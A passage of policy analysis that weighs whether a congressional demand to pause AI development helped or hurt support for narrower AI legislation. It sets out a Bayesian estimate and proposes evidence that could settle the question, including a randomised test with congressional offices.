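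The failure of the Senate talks is only weak evidence about whether the pause demand helped or hurt, because the recess and the president's opposition would probably have stalled them anyway. Suppose an observer had thought it equally likely that the demand would help, make no difference or hurt, and had put the chance of the talks stalling at 75%, 85% and 90% in those three cases. After seeing them stall, the observer should put the three possibilities at 30%, 34% and 36%, close to the original one-third each.

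The dates don't help much either. Sanders and Casar were asking for a ban for only five days before Coxon's post, and the Senate was on its summer break. After that, the warning, Amodei's essay and the campaign for the bill all reached legislators together. The most likely reading is that the incidents and the insiders' warnings did most of the work, and that the pause demand had only a small effect in either direction. It's a tentative conclusion, and better evidence could overturn it:

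- Dated drafts of the Thune–Klobuchar bill. If the duty of care and the power to block models were already there in August, neither Coxon nor the ban can take credit for them. If negotiators added them in mid-September, their emails might show whose arguments they were answering.
- The dates on which members sponsor each bill in the new Congress. If Sanders and Casar reintroduce the ban some weeks before or after the smaller bills, researchers can see whether sponsors of those bills arrive faster or slower once the ban is back in the news.
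- What opponents say about audits. Harm is more likely if they start describing an audit requirement as the first step to a moratorium, especially in districts where nobody had said so before September.
- A randomised test with congressional offices. A group could tell half of them about the ban before asking for support on an audit bill, and ask the other half for the same support without mentioning it. With about 250 offices in each half, it would have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 42%.

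The last of these would be the most informative, and a group that already briefs legislators could run it at little extra cost. The group would have to answer truthfully if any office asked about the ban, and accept that the result might count against its own strategy.
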